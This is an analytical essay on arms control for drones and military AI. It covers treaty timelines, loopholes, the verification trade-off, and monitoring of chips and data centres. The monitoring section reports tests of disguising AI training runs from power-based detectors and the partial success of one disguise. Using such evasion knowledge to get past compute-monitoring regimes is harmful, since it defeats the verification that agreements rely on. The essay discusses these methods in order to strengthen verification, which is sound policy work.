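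American weapons change much more slowly than American chatbots. Axe notes that the US Army is only now buying its first heavy bomber drones, a type that Ukraine developed in spring 2022, and he puts the American development cycle at three or four years. Zagorodnyuk adds that contractors often control the software and maintenance data for American equipment, so soldiers cannot modify it as Ukrainian units do. So the pace in Ukraine is a poor guide to how fast the United States or China would change its weapons in peacetime, though it may be a better guide to what they would do in a war.

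### How long treaties take

The table below compares the time from first formal talks to entry into force with the six-month drone cycle described by Schwennesen and his co-authors. It also shows how much quarterly sales of AI computing power would grow over the same period if they kept doubling every nine months.

| Agreement | Talks to entry into force | Drone cycles | Growth in new computing power |
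|---|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty | 1966–1967, 1.3 years | 3 | 3-fold |
| New START | 2009–2011, 1.7 years | 3 | 5-fold |
| Washington Naval Treaty | 1921–1923, 1.8 years | 4 | 5-fold |
| Landmine treaty | 1996–1999, 2.4 years | 5 | 9-fold |
| SALT I | 1969–1972, 2.9 years | 6 | 14-fold |
| Treaty on intermediate-range missiles (INF) | 1981–1988, 6.5 years | 13 | 400-fold |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980–1997, 17 years | 34 | Too long to project |

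Two or three generations of drones would have appeared during even the quickest of these treaty negotiations. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, which began in 2014, have already lasted longer than most of them.

But the time a treaty takes varies. The Soviet Union walked out of the INF talks in 1983 and stayed away for more than a year. Negotiators finished the text quickly once Mikhail Gorbachev wanted an agreement. New START was fast partly because negotiators could reuse definitions and inspection procedures from an earlier treaty. Faster drafting would not have saved much of the time in the table, because negotiators spent it waiting for governments to change their minds.

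The comparison also wrongly assumes that every new version of a weapon makes the agreement obsolete. A ban on attacking hospitals with drones would apply equally to radio-controlled, fibre-optic and autonomous drones. An innovation can undermine a limit only if it changes something that the limit's wording or value depends on.

### Rules that describe the old weapon

In 1899, a peace conference at The Hague adopted a declaration against poison gas before any army had used it on a large scale. The parties promised not to use projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened more than 5,000 cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry it towards the French lines. Germany could argue that it had kept its promise because it had released the gas from cylinders in trenches rather than from projectiles.

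The drafters had defined the weapon by the delivery method they expected. Drone rules could easily repeat this mistake. If states had agreed in 2023 to restrict remotely piloted drones and defined them by their radio link, the agreement would not have covered the fibre-optic drones of 2024. Military units can also change a weapon after its legal review. Schwennesen and colleagues found that Ukrainian units sometimes modify their systems immediately before use, so the weapon they use may differ from the one reviewers approved.

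Better wording would probably not have prevented gas warfare, though. The Hague rules also banned poison in general, and Germany ignored that ban. Britain released chlorine from cylinders five months after Ypres, and from 1916 both sides fired shells filled with lethal gas, which the declaration had specifically banned. The loophole gave Germany an excuse for the first attack. After that, each side used gas because the other did and because commanders hoped it would break the stalemate.

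Submarines caused a different problem, because the rules covered them but their crews could hardly comply. Under the customary law of naval warfare, a warship that stopped an enemy merchant vessel could sink it only after getting the people on board to safety. A cruiser could do this, but a submarine had no room for passengers and no spare crew to take a captured ship to port. It also had to surface first, and on the surface a merchant ship with a single gun could sink it. Germany abandoned the rules in 1915, partly returned to them under American pressure, and abandoned them again in 1917.

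The London Naval Treaty of 1930 required submarines to follow the same rules as surface ships, even though a world war had already shown how submarines fought. Governments repeated this requirement in 1936, and Germany accepted it. Germany and Britain both soon stopped following the rules in the Second World War, and the United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. The rule failed because it took away nearly everything that made a submarine useful against merchant shipping, and after 20 years of experience no one had written a more realistic one.

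A rule that a human must be able to call off every attack would work only if the operator stayed connected to the weapon. Russian and Ukrainian jammers cut such connections every day, and a drone built to keep fighting without contact could comply only by giving up its main advantage. A fibre-optic drone could comply easily because jammers can't cut its link, so the rule's success depends more on which kinds of drones are developed than on how fast.

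### Keeping options open

States may refuse a limit because they do not yet know what they would be giving up. At The Hague in 1899, the American delegate Alfred Thayer Mahan, a naval officer and historian, rejected the declaration on gas, which the United States never signed. He argued that no country had a working gas shell or had tested one properly, so delegates could not tell whether the weapon would be decisive or needlessly cruel.

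The same 1899 conference banned dropping explosives from balloons, but only for five years. Another American delegate, William Crozier, had asked for the time limit. Balloons drifted with the wind and would hit people at random, but he thought steerable aircraft might one day shorten battles and spare lives. By the second Hague conference in 1907, inventors had built steerable airships and the first aeroplanes. The conference renewed the ban, but Germany, France and Russia declined to join it. They had given up nothing by accepting the ban in 1899, when the weapon seemed worthless, but eight years of progress had made it something they might want to use.

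Fast innovation makes this caution more reasonable, because a device that is useless now may become important within a few years. In Ukraine, drones caused less than 10 percent of casualties in 2022 and more than 70 percent by 2025, according to Kostiuk and colleagues. A general who had agreed in 2022 to give up small attack drones would soon have regretted it, unless the enemy had kept the same promise.

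### Going around the limited item

SALT I, the first agreement to limit American and Soviet nuclear missiles, shows how innovation can get around a limit without breaking it. In 1972 the two countries froze their numbers of land-based missile launchers and capped those on submarines. The agreement limited launchers, which were easy to count from satellites, but not how many warheads each missile carried.

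By then the United States was already fitting missiles with several warheads that could each hit a different target, known as MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles). The United States eventually deployed 550 Minuteman III missiles with three warheads each, so 550 launchers could deliver 1,650 warheads. The Soviet Union began deploying its own MIRVs around 1975, and its largest missile could carry as many as ten. The freeze made MIRVs more attractive, since adding warheads was one of the few ways left to expand. Nelson (2022), in *How Emerging Technology Is Breaking Arms Control*, quotes Robert Jervis's warning that banning an activity may increase the incentive to engage in it.

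A cap on the number of military drones would have a similar weakness. Kostiuk and his co-authors report that even simple navigation and aiming software has made drones more likely to hit moving vehicles. In a hypothetical example, if better software raised the share of drones that hit from 20 to 60 percent, an army allowed 100,000 drones could expect 60,000 hits instead of 20,000 without exceeding the cap.

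SALT I left out MIRVs because the United States was ahead and wanted to use its lead, not because innovation outpaced the talks. The United States first tested MIRVs in 1968, more than a year before the talks began, and both governments discussed banning them. By Jennings's count, strategic weapons then underwent a major change about every five years, so the negotiators finished within one innovation cycle. In 1970 the Americans proposed a ban that required inspections on Soviet territory, which Moscow was sure to refuse. The Soviet Union proposed to ban production and deployment but not testing, which would have let it catch up.

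The American lead in MIRVs lasted about five years. Soviet missiles were bigger and could carry more warheads, and by the end of the 1970s American officials feared that a Soviet first strike could destroy most of their land-based missiles. Henry Kissinger, who had overseen the arms control talks, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about what a world with MIRVs would be like.

### What a cheater gains before discovery

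A secret violation gives a larger advantage when the technology is improving quickly. Suppose two states agree to freeze a capability and one secretly keeps developing it. If the capability doubles every five years, the cheater will be 15 percent ahead after one year and 32 percent ahead after two. If it doubles every nine months, the cheater will have 2.5 times its rival's capability after one year and more than six times after two. A delay in detection that is tolerable in the first case could allow a breakout in the second, meaning a gain too large or too quick for the other side to answer in time.

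The Soviet biological weapons programme is an example of innovation undermining an agreed limit. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972, and a year later American scientists showed how to transfer genes between organisms. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then set up a secret organisation, Biopreparat, partly to use the new genetics to make more dangerous germs. Western governments had suspicions, but they learned the scale of the work only when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Advances in biology during those years greatly expanded what a cheater could do. But the convention had no inspections, so the speed of those advances cannot be blamed for the long delay in uncovering the programme.

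If both sides resume at the same rate after the cheating is discovered, the cheater keeps its sixfold advantage indefinitely. But a rival that can copy the innovation, as with drone software, may wipe out the advantage within weeks.

Even a brief advantage can have lasting results. In October 2025 Russian armoured vehicles began advancing under winter fog, which the ordinary cameras on most Ukrainian drones could not see through. Ukraine fitted many of its drones with thermal cameras, and average Russian gains fell from about 27 square miles a day at the start of December to four by the end of the month, though the cameras may not have been the only reason. By then, according to CEPA, the fog had helped Russian forces break into Pokrovsk, a fortified city that Ukraine had defended for more than a year. A state that secretly broke an arms agreement might likewise need its advantage for only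 a few weeks, although nobody broke an agreement in this case.

### Control lists

To keep sensitive technology from spreading, governments list goods that companies may not export without permission. These lists go out of date unless officials keep adding to them. Nuclear exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group after India's nuclear test of 1974, but according to Nelson they did not update their list to cover newer civilian equipment with nuclear uses until the early 1990s. By then a state with nuclear ambitions had already exploited the gap.

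Software is especially hard to put on a control list. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which about 40 states coordinate export controls on conventional arms and related technology, added software for breaking into computer networks to its list. Members wanted to stop repressive governments from buying it to spy on their citizens, but the wording also covered tools that security companies use to find and repair weaknesses, and the industry objected fiercely. Members revised the text in 2017, and the United States did not publish its own rule until 2021.

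Nelson blames the pace of innovation, but her examples suggest other causes as well. The trouble in 2013 arose mainly because attackers and defenders need the same software, and it would have arisen even if that software had not changed for a decade. She also notes that anyone can email a design file, including one for a 3D-printed gun or a part of a nuclear centrifuge, and keeping the list up to date would not stop that.

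Politics also slows the lists down. The Wassenaar Arrangement works by consensus, and Russia is a member. Since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, several other members have introduced their own controls on technologies such as quantum computers, because they could specify what they wanted to control but lacked Russia's agreement.

In Ukraine, regulators also face the risk that stricter rules could help the enemy. CNAS's *Ukraine Symposium* (2025) describes them as struggling to legislate fast enough to keep up with the battlefield, while trying to keep autonomous weapons within international law against an opponent that does not observe it.

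### How speed can help restraint

Fast innovation can also make a limit more acceptable because it shortens leads. Suppose that in each year of a race the leader gains 10 and the follower loses 12, perhaps because its soldiers die or it has to buy emergency defences. A state that expects to lead half the time loses 1 a year on average, so it would be better off with a ban.

The current leader has more to give up. Suppose a ban takes away 10 for each year its lead would have lasted, then gives back 1 a year after that. If the lead would have lasted ten years, the leader loses 100 and needs another century to recover it. If the lead would have lasted six months, the leader loses only 5 and comes out ahead after about five and a half years. These numbers are invented and ignore that governments value the near future more, but they show why a leader has less reason to refuse a ban when its lead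 is short.

Leads in the drone war seem to be short-lived. Ryan wrote that Ukraine had been better at tactical adaptation in 2024, but that by October 2025 front-line commanders thought Russia was slightly ahead. Schwennesen and colleagues, writing in 2026, still considered Russian innovation markedly slower, so even observers on the spot disagree about who leads. In such a race, either side might be the next to face a weapon it does not understand.

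States could benefit from warning each other about a dangerous failure in an AI system, or about a test that a rival's software might mistake for an attack. Governments usually keep such things secret to protect their lead. Secrecy protects that lead less if the rival will find out within months anyway, while a warning could still prevent an accidental war. The channel for AI incidents that Trump and Xi agreed to set up in September 2026 would therefore do little to weaken either side.

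To accept limits, leaders must believe their lead will pass. Hegseth's strategy assumes the American lead will last, since it calls on the armed forces to build on that lead and to update their systems "faster than the enemy can adapt". American officials held a similar belief about their lead in MIRVs.

Innovation also creates weapons that no army depends on yet, and these are easier to ban. Examples include the ban on blinding lasers and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to put nuclear weapons in orbit. The treaty took 16 months to negotiate and bring into force, during the space race, when rockets were improving rapidly. Neither country had placed such weapons in orbit, and missiles on the ground could already deliver them to their targets. The Soviet Union later fielded a missile that entered orbit but came down before completing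 a full circuit, which American officials did not regard as a violation. Neither side has been found to have stationed nuclear weapons in space.

The superpowers were willing to ban orbital weapons while they were still unproven because they saw little use for them. Mahan refused to ban gas shells, which were also unproven, because he thought gas might turn out to be decisive. Fully autonomous weapons are harder to ban than orbital bombs were, because jamming already gives armies a strong reason to want them. They are still immature, though, and a ban would be easier now than after an army had reorganised itself around them. That could happen quickly, as drones went from a minor cause of casualties to the main one in about three years.

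### Speed, value and distrust

Many limits on old technology have collapsed, which suggests that fast innovation is not the main barrier to arms control. Anti-personnel landmines have changed little in decades, and more than 160 states had joined a treaty banning them. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left it between December 2025 and February 2026 because their governments feared a Russian invasion and wanted every available means of slowing one.

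The nuclear agreement with Iran mostly limited centrifuges, some of them based on designs from the 1970s. The United States withdrew in 2018 because President Trump thought the deal too weak, although international inspectors were reporting that Iran had kept its main commitments. The United States and Russia both left the Open Skies Treaty after quarrels over where observation planes could fly.

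The reason the INF Treaty ended in 2019 is more disputed, but cheating and the rivalry with China explain it better than innovation does. Nelson attributes the treaty's end to disagreements over newer missiles and drones, and considers it evidence that treaties cannot keep pace with technology. But the main American accusation concerned a Russian ground-launched cruise missile, a class of weapon the treaty had explicitly banned in 1987. The United States also disliked a limit that bound it but not China.

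Some limits have lasted despite rapid change. The treaty restricting American and Soviet missile defences survived from 1972 to 2002, while engineers moved from interceptors with nuclear warheads to ones that destroy a missile by hitting it. It ended when an American government decided it wanted defences against smaller states such as North Korea. There are too few cases to compare how often limits fail for fast-changing and slow-changing technologies, and nobody knows how many limits governments never proposed because the weapon was changing too quickly. But in nearly all these cases, the decisive change was in how much a government wanted the weapon or trusted its rivals.

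Fast innovation undermines agreed limits mostly by outpacing governments' attempts to repair them. After the First World War, governments replaced the narrow declaration on gas projectiles with the Geneva protocol of 1925, which covers all poisonous gases and similar materials, however an army delivers them. The superpowers eventually closed the gap in SALT I by counting warheads as well as launchers in START I, which entered into force in December 1994, 22 years after SALT I. Nuclear missiles changed slowly enough for such a late repair to be useful. If they had followed a six-month innovation cycle, they would have gone through more than 40 further versions by then.

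## Verifying limits on a technology that keeps changing

Updating a limit helps only if each side can check that the other complies with the new version. A permitted military AI system may differ from a banned one only in its software, which inspectors cannot see from outside and the owner can replace in minutes. Letting inspectors examine the software would help, but it could also show an adversary how to defeat the system.

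### Why states refuse inspections

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states seldom limit their arms because of a transparency-security trade-off, in which access that proves compliance may also expose weaknesses that the other side can exploit. The usual explanation, fear of cheating, is incomplete in their view because a state could remove that fear by letting its rival look wherever it liked.

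Their model has an arming state, which could build a new weapon, and a monitoring state, which wants to prevent this. In each period, the monitoring state either starts a conflict (a war or its own arms build-up) or offers to settle their dispute. The arming state decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to accept the offer. If it accepts, it can still try to build the weapon in secret, at a cost of k. The attempt succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the monitoring state detects it with probability τ, which is higher when inspectors are present.

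Under a deal, the arming state promises not to build the weapon and gets a better settlement in return. It has no reason to cheat in secret if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The left side is what the arming state can expect to lose if the deal ends. The right side is the temptation to cheat, where G is how much the weapon would improve that state's position. S is what the two states save by avoiding a conflict, and δ is again the discount factor. A successful attempt to arm also ends the deal, because in the model everyone learns of the new weapon at once.

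As an invented example, suppose the dispute is worth 1,000. In a conflict, the monitoring state would get 600, the arming state would get 300, and the other 100 would be lost, so S is 100. With the new weapon, the arming state would get 700, so G is 400. Let k be 20 and δ be 0.9. If each secret attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, the monitoring state needs to detect only 9 percent of failed attempts to make cheating unattractive. If the chance of success is 20 percent, it needs to detect 47 percent. Monitoring that was good enough for one generation of weapons may therefore be too weak for the next if cheaters can build the new one faster.

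Inspections must also be safe for the state that admits them. In the example with a 20 percent chance of success, suppose the inspectors' findings would raise the monitoring state's result in a conflict from 600 to more than about 642. Under any settlement, either the monitoring state would then rather attack, or the arming state would rather expel the inspectors and build the weapon.

In the model, a deal would always be possible if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, however tempting the weapon was. This result assumes periods short enough that a cheater cannot gain much before its rival reacts, which may not hold for software that an army can install overnight.

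### Iraq, the interwar years and the Cold War

Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is the starkest of Coe and Vaynman's cases. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the office in charge of his personal security. That office was also responsible for hiding weapons programmes, so inspectors had good reason to visit it. But the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials mostly took his obstruction as evidence of guilt, and the United States invaded in 2003.

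Between the world wars, the Washington Naval Treaty worked without inspections because shipyards took years to build a battleship and could hardly hide one. Armies and air forces were harder to monitor, since factories could switch from civilian aircraft to bombers. France wanted inspections, but Britain resisted them because its stocks of war material had run low. The head of the British navy worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard", which might have led France to doubt that Britain could help defend it.

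American and Soviet negotiators found a way to verify the INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles while protecting their secrets. In the first round of talks, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not safely accept them itself. In the second, it proposed continuous access to a single missile factory, with a sensor that could detect a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. Both governments decided that the remaining risk was small.

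These cases show that the trade-off can prevent an agreement, but not how often it does. Iraq is an extreme example, since few governments admit inspectors from a country trying to overthrow them. Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40 percent of all arming in the past two centuries. That figure measures the size of the races, which other disputes also helped to sustain.

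The theory does help explain why so many treaties have no inspectors. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (2026), Wan, Tefera and colleagues examined 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40 percent had no oversight at all. They call this a political choice, and a fragile one. In some cases, though, it may have been sensible, because the parties could already see what they needed to. More worryingly, they also found that states made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

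### Telling military from civilian use

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) uses two variables to predict how severe the trade-off will be for a given technology. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell the technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on what the technology looks like, how it is developed, where it is deployed and how fast it can be converted between those uses. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspecting a widely used technology is riskier because inspectors are more likely to see other valuable things.

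They applied the variables to 24 kinds of armament, some of which changed category over time. They did not code AI training clusters, the large groups of linked chips that developers use to train models. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) places these clusters somewhere between missile silos and biotechnology.

| Technology | Can observers tell military from civilian use? | How widely do people use it? | Prospects for limits |
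|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles in silos, 1970–2020 | Yes | For a few tasks | Best |
| Biotechnology, 1953–2020 | No | Little in armed forces, widely in industry | Worst |
| Drones, 1982–2006 | Yes | Widely in armed forces, little elsewhere | Modest |
| Drones, 2006–2020 | No | Widely in both | Worst |
| AI training clusters | The building is visible, the work inside is not | Widely in industry, and for some military and intelligence work | Uncertain |

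Technical change can make verification easier or harder. Cheap commercial drones made armed drones harder to pick out. Long-range missiles, by contrast, became easier to tell apart from space rockets. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union launched missiles and spacecraft from similar pads, but by the early 1970s it kept its missiles in silos and used larger rockets for space.

Vaynman and Volpe think this change explains why the superpowers could agree on missile limits in 1972 after failing to agree on a freeze in 1964. Vaynman's earlier article with Coe credited better satellites. Both changes probably mattered, since analysts needed good photographs to tell a silo from a launch pad.

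Vaynman and Volpe predict that military AI will be both hard to distinguish and widely integrated, and that efforts to control it will face insurmountable challenges. None of their 24 cases tests this prediction directly, because they left out technologies that only improve other weapons, which is mostly what military AI does. They also suggest regulating what states do with AI instead of what AI they possess, but violations may then be discovered only after they cause damage.

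### Checking the autonomy of a weapon

No instrument can yet verify limits on software the way radiation detectors verified limits on missiles. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how inspectors under the INF Treaty measured neutrons from warheads to distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks have no method whose results all experts would accept as proof of what a system will do.

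Hardware inspections are most useful for showing what a drone cannot do. A drone with no onboard processor cannot recognise a target after losing contact with its pilot. Finding a processor proves much less, because a module like the one on Ukraine's Kolibri drone might also run software that picks targets by itself.

The owner could also install banned software after the inspectors leave. Lamberth and Scharre suggest fitting weapons with devices that report any change to their software, or storing the permitted program in memory that nobody can rewrite. But a routine update on the eve of a conflict could set off an alarm and look like a violation. A drone with permanent software would be easier to regulate but might be useless within months in a war like the one in Ukraine.

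An agreement can limit something visible instead of software. Several Cold War treaties banned or limited whole classes of missile, including those with conventional warheads, because inspectors could count missiles more easily than they could check what was inside. States worried about autonomous swarms could ban all small armed drones. That would include remotely piloted drones, which neither Russia nor Ukraine is likely to give up while drones cause most of the casualties at the front.

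Observation is a better way to check compliance when the rule covers visible behaviour. Lamberth and Scharre propose rules for how uncrewed ships should act near other vessels. A nearby crew could see whether such a ship kept its distance, whatever program was steering it. But watching an attack does not usually show who chose the target. A drone that loses its radio link, flies another 500 metres and hits a truck looks the same from the ground whether the pilot or the software picked the truck. A demonstration on a test range could show which of them chooses targets, but only for the software installed that day.

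Records of engagements could supply some of the missing evidence. A record might include the video, the software version and the time an operator designated the target. If a drone loses contact, the part of the record it sent before the link failed would be especially useful, because it could show whether a person had already chosen the target.

However, the weapon's owner would keep these records and might forge them. Soon after each attack, the owner could give inspectors a digital fingerprint of each file. This is a short code computed from the file, and altering the file would produce a different code. Inspectors could then check that nobody had edited the record since, but not that the original was genuine or that the owner had recorded every attack. Complete records would also reveal how an army finds its targets, so an army at war would be reluctant to hand them over. The records would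 probably help more in investigating a single disputed attack than in proving that a whole army had complied.

### Monitoring chips and data centres

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues that computing power is suitable for monitoring because developers of the most advanced AI models need enormous amounts of it and find it hard to hide. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China restrict the scale of AI training. Verification is central to the plan because the parties would not trust each other.

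*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) explains how inspectors could monitor limits on AI, beginning by locating the AI chips. Owners would declare their chips, and inspectors would visit to count them and install cameras to make sure none left the building. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory, which is practical because few companies can make them. Alternatively, a chip could prove roughly where it was by exchanging signals with servers in known places, since a quick reply cannot have come from far away. This would fail if someone extracted the secret key that identifies the chip.

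Inspectors would then exclude sites too small to carry out a banned training run. This is difficult because several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each might train a model together. A government trying to hide a run would be more likely to split it across sites than a company with nothing to hide would be.

At the remaining sites, inspectors would account for how the chips were used. A data centre with 100,000 chips provides 72 million chip-hours over 30 days, where a chip-hour is one chip working for one hour. If a banned run needed 7.2 million chip-hours, the owner would have to account for more than 90 percent of the total to show that it could not have carried one out. Inspectors could rerun a sample of the declared jobs in a computing facility that both sides trusted and check that the results matched. They could also judge the type of work from power use or network traffic.

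Another method is to restrict the connections between chips. Chips must exchange far more data to train a large model than to answer users' questions. An agreement might allow groups of 128 well-connected chips but permit only slow links between groups. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology.

A 2024 report concluded that most of the verification methods it reviewed needed years of research, though physical inspections could often replace them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) found that states could verify many possible agreements without speculative technology, and estimated that they could verify rules for data centres within a few years with serious effort. Both reports nevertheless expect governments to spend a lot of money and admit foreigners to sensitive places.

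*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends six layers of verification, with methods including devices on chips, network taps, power sensors and whistleblower programmes. Using several methods can compensate for weaknesses in each. If three independent methods each missed half of all violations, together they would miss only one in eight, though they would miss more if a single trick could fool all three.

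### The tests of 2026

Until recently there was little evidence on whether these methods would work against an operator trying to cheat. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) reported that software could accurately classify the work on cooperative cloud services, but that nobody had systematically tested the software against deliberate deception. It also warned that power use alone could not distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation.

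Researchers have since begun to fill this gap. In June, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) tested whether measurements that chips already report could reveal training that operators tried to disguise. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) recorded the electric current that an Nvidia H200 chip drew during different kinds of work, including declared tasks with training hidden inside them.

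*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program that detects AI training from a data centre's power use. When many chips train a model together, they repeat the same cycle of steps, which creates a rhythm in the whole building's power use. The program looks for this rhythm in meter readings taken at least twice a second. On simulated data, it detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

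Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm, and only one worked. At its strongest, it hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations, but over a full day the program still detected at least 87 percent of runs disguised this way. In small-scale training, the disguise also required about two to four times as much computing power to produce an equally good model.

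An alarm within a day would leave time to respond to a training run that lasts for weeks. If the method worked as well in real data centres, it could detect cheating soon enough for punishment to deter it. However, real data centres run many jobs at once, and their owners might think of a disguise other than the eight tested. The daily results had a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent. At that rate, checking 1,000 honest sites every day would produce about one false alarm a day, so the parties would need a quick way to resolve them.

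*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes fingerprinting all the data that enters or leaves a cluster. Inspectors could then use the fingerprints to check the owner's account of the cluster's work. The system is still a design, and it does not settle which kinds of work an agreement should allow.

### Why a fixed limit on computing power loosens

Even perfect monitoring of chips would not show how capable a model was. An agreement that limits training computation uses a measurable quantity as a proxy for the capability it is meant to control. Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation, so a fixed limit allows more capable models each year.

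If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, then after two years a developer could use the permitted amount to train a model that would once have needed nine times as much. Lamberth and Scharre report that the computation needed to reach a given score at recognising images halved every nine months between 2012 and 2021, which is a fall of about 2.5-fold a year. That figure is five years old and comes from image recognition, so the rate for today's large models may be higher or lower.

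| Years after the agreement | Effective limit if needs fall threefold a year | If needs halve every nine months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 times the original | 2.5 times |
| 2 | 9 times | 6 times |
| 3 | 27 times | 16 times |
| 5 | 243 times | 102 times |

A fixed limit on computation would still slow development. According to the United Nations, the computation used to train the most advanced models has doubled about every six months for a decade, which is a 16-fold increase every two years. Combined with the ninefold gain from better methods, that growth would have the effect of a 144-fold increase in computation over two years. A limit would leave only the ninefold gain, so it could be worth having even though it would not stop progress.

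The parties could lower the limit every year to keep the permitted capability constant, but they would then have to monitor smaller and smaller sites. A run that needed 90,000 chips at the start would need 10,000 after two years. If chips also doubled in speed every two and a half years, as they were doing when Lamberth and Scharre wrote, it would need about 5,700. Scher and Thiergart feared that a cheater could use a site close to that size unnoticed, and many more organisations could afford one.

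A further problem is the computation used for inference, which means running a trained model to answer a question or do a task. A reasoning model can work on a hard problem for much longer before it answers, and Daley points out that this can add new capabilities without a new training run. A developer could therefore keep within the training limit and still get better results by using more chips to run the model.

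This weakens the case for monitoring only training, which Lamberth and Scharre considered the best point of control because inference needed so much less computation. It also weakens the plan to restrict links between groups of chips, since that plan deliberately allows efficient inference. Inspectors would have to find every copy of a powerful model and watch how its owner used it. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the model's weights in one closely monitored data centre. That would be much harder for a military model, whose users might need it on ships or near a front line.

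Limits on training would do little to control small recognition programs in drones. Such limits are better suited to large models that plan operations, write software for cyberattacks or help to develop other AI.

### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley, a professor at Western University in Canada, argues that better sensors and analysis can make agreements harder rather than easier. He considers an agreement under which the United States and China would each have to declare any training run above a certain size in advance and let the other monitor it. Neither would have to stop its training runs, but each would get a warning of what the other was doing, as with a confidence-building measure.

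Even this modest arrangement could reveal a lot. Regular reports on chip use might show how often a laboratory ran experiments, and outages would show how reliable a country's computing infrastructure was. An analyst could combine the reports with satellite pictures and job advertisements to estimate when the next model would be ready. AI makes such analysis easier, and a rival could store the data until it had a better program for studying them.

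Daley thinks these problems make each other worse. A government that fears spying restricts what it discloses. Its rival is then less sure that the government is complying and asks for more access, which increases the fear of spying. Better analysis may help detect cheating, but it also makes each disclosure riskier.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, a new verification method leaves more room for a deal if it greatly increases the chance of catching a cheater and reveals few other secrets, as the INF sensor did. A method that reveals many other secrets leaves less room. Satellites also helped the superpowers reach agreements, because each side could watch the other without asking permission.

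Vaynman's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) similarly predicts that technology will help when it improves what states can see on their own. For methods that need the other side's consent, the paper stresses "demonstrable control", meaning that the monitored state can confirm what the equipment collects. A power meter outside a data centre might meet this condition, because both sides could examine the meter and agree how often it takes readings. An AI system that searched all of a laboratory's records would meet it less easily.

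Daley's argument is therefore a good reason to be careful about which data inspectors collect, but not to prefer weak monitoring. His feedback loop is also a prediction, since the United States and China have not yet tried to negotiate an agreement of this kind. They might refuse for the simpler reason that, as Daley accepts, a country which expected a lasting advantage from reaching advanced AI first would have little interest in warning its rival.

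### Three inspections or seven

Even with better verification technology, governments must decide how much certainty is enough. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so some inspections on the ground seemed necessary. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year, while the United States wanted seven. The two sides also disagreed about how to carry them out, and the talks failed. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed intrusive inspections.

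A simplified example shows why scientists could not settle whether three or seven inspections a year were enough. Suppose there were 20 suspicious tremors a year and inspectors picked which ones to investigate at random. If one tremor was a secret test, three inspections would have a 15 percent chance of finding it and seven would have a 35 percent chance. If four were secret tests, the chance of finding at least one would be 51 percent with three inspections and 85 percent with seven. Seven inspections would improve the odds, but neither number would guarantee finding a test.

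Whether 15 percent is enough depends on how tempted the other side is to cheat. In the earlier example of secret arming, it would be more than enough to deter a state with a 10 percent chance of success but far too little to deter one with a 20 percent chance. Governments cannot measure a rival's temptation, so officials who distrust the rival more will ask for more inspections.

People who dislike an agreement for other reasons may also use technical doubts to defeat it. Daley draws here on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. Opponents of a complete test ban pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was possible but required suitable rock, extensive digging and luck in avoiding other signs of a test. Opponents assumed that a cheater would manage all of this, while supporters dwelt on what could go wrong.

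Officials could easily have the same argument over Kimpson and colleagues' results. One might be impressed that their program still caught 87 percent of the best-hidden runs, while another might refuse to sign an agreement because it missed 13 percent.

Domestic politics can also help agreements. Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), finds that a change of leader or social unrest can sometimes make arms control between adversaries possible, according to New Books Network's summary.

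### Protecting secrets and testing together

One reply to Daley is to design checks that reveal only whether a state is complying. Nuclear scientists have worked on "information barriers", which remove sensitive details from a measurement before an inspector sees it. They have also worked on zero-knowledge methods, which can confirm that two warheads are the same without revealing their design.

Something similar may be possible for AI. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor, attached to an AI chip, that could compare the chip's memory with the work its owner had declared. An enclosure would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. They thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Some Nvidia chips can already run approved code in a protected area that keeps each party's data secret, though they may not be secure against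 a determined government.

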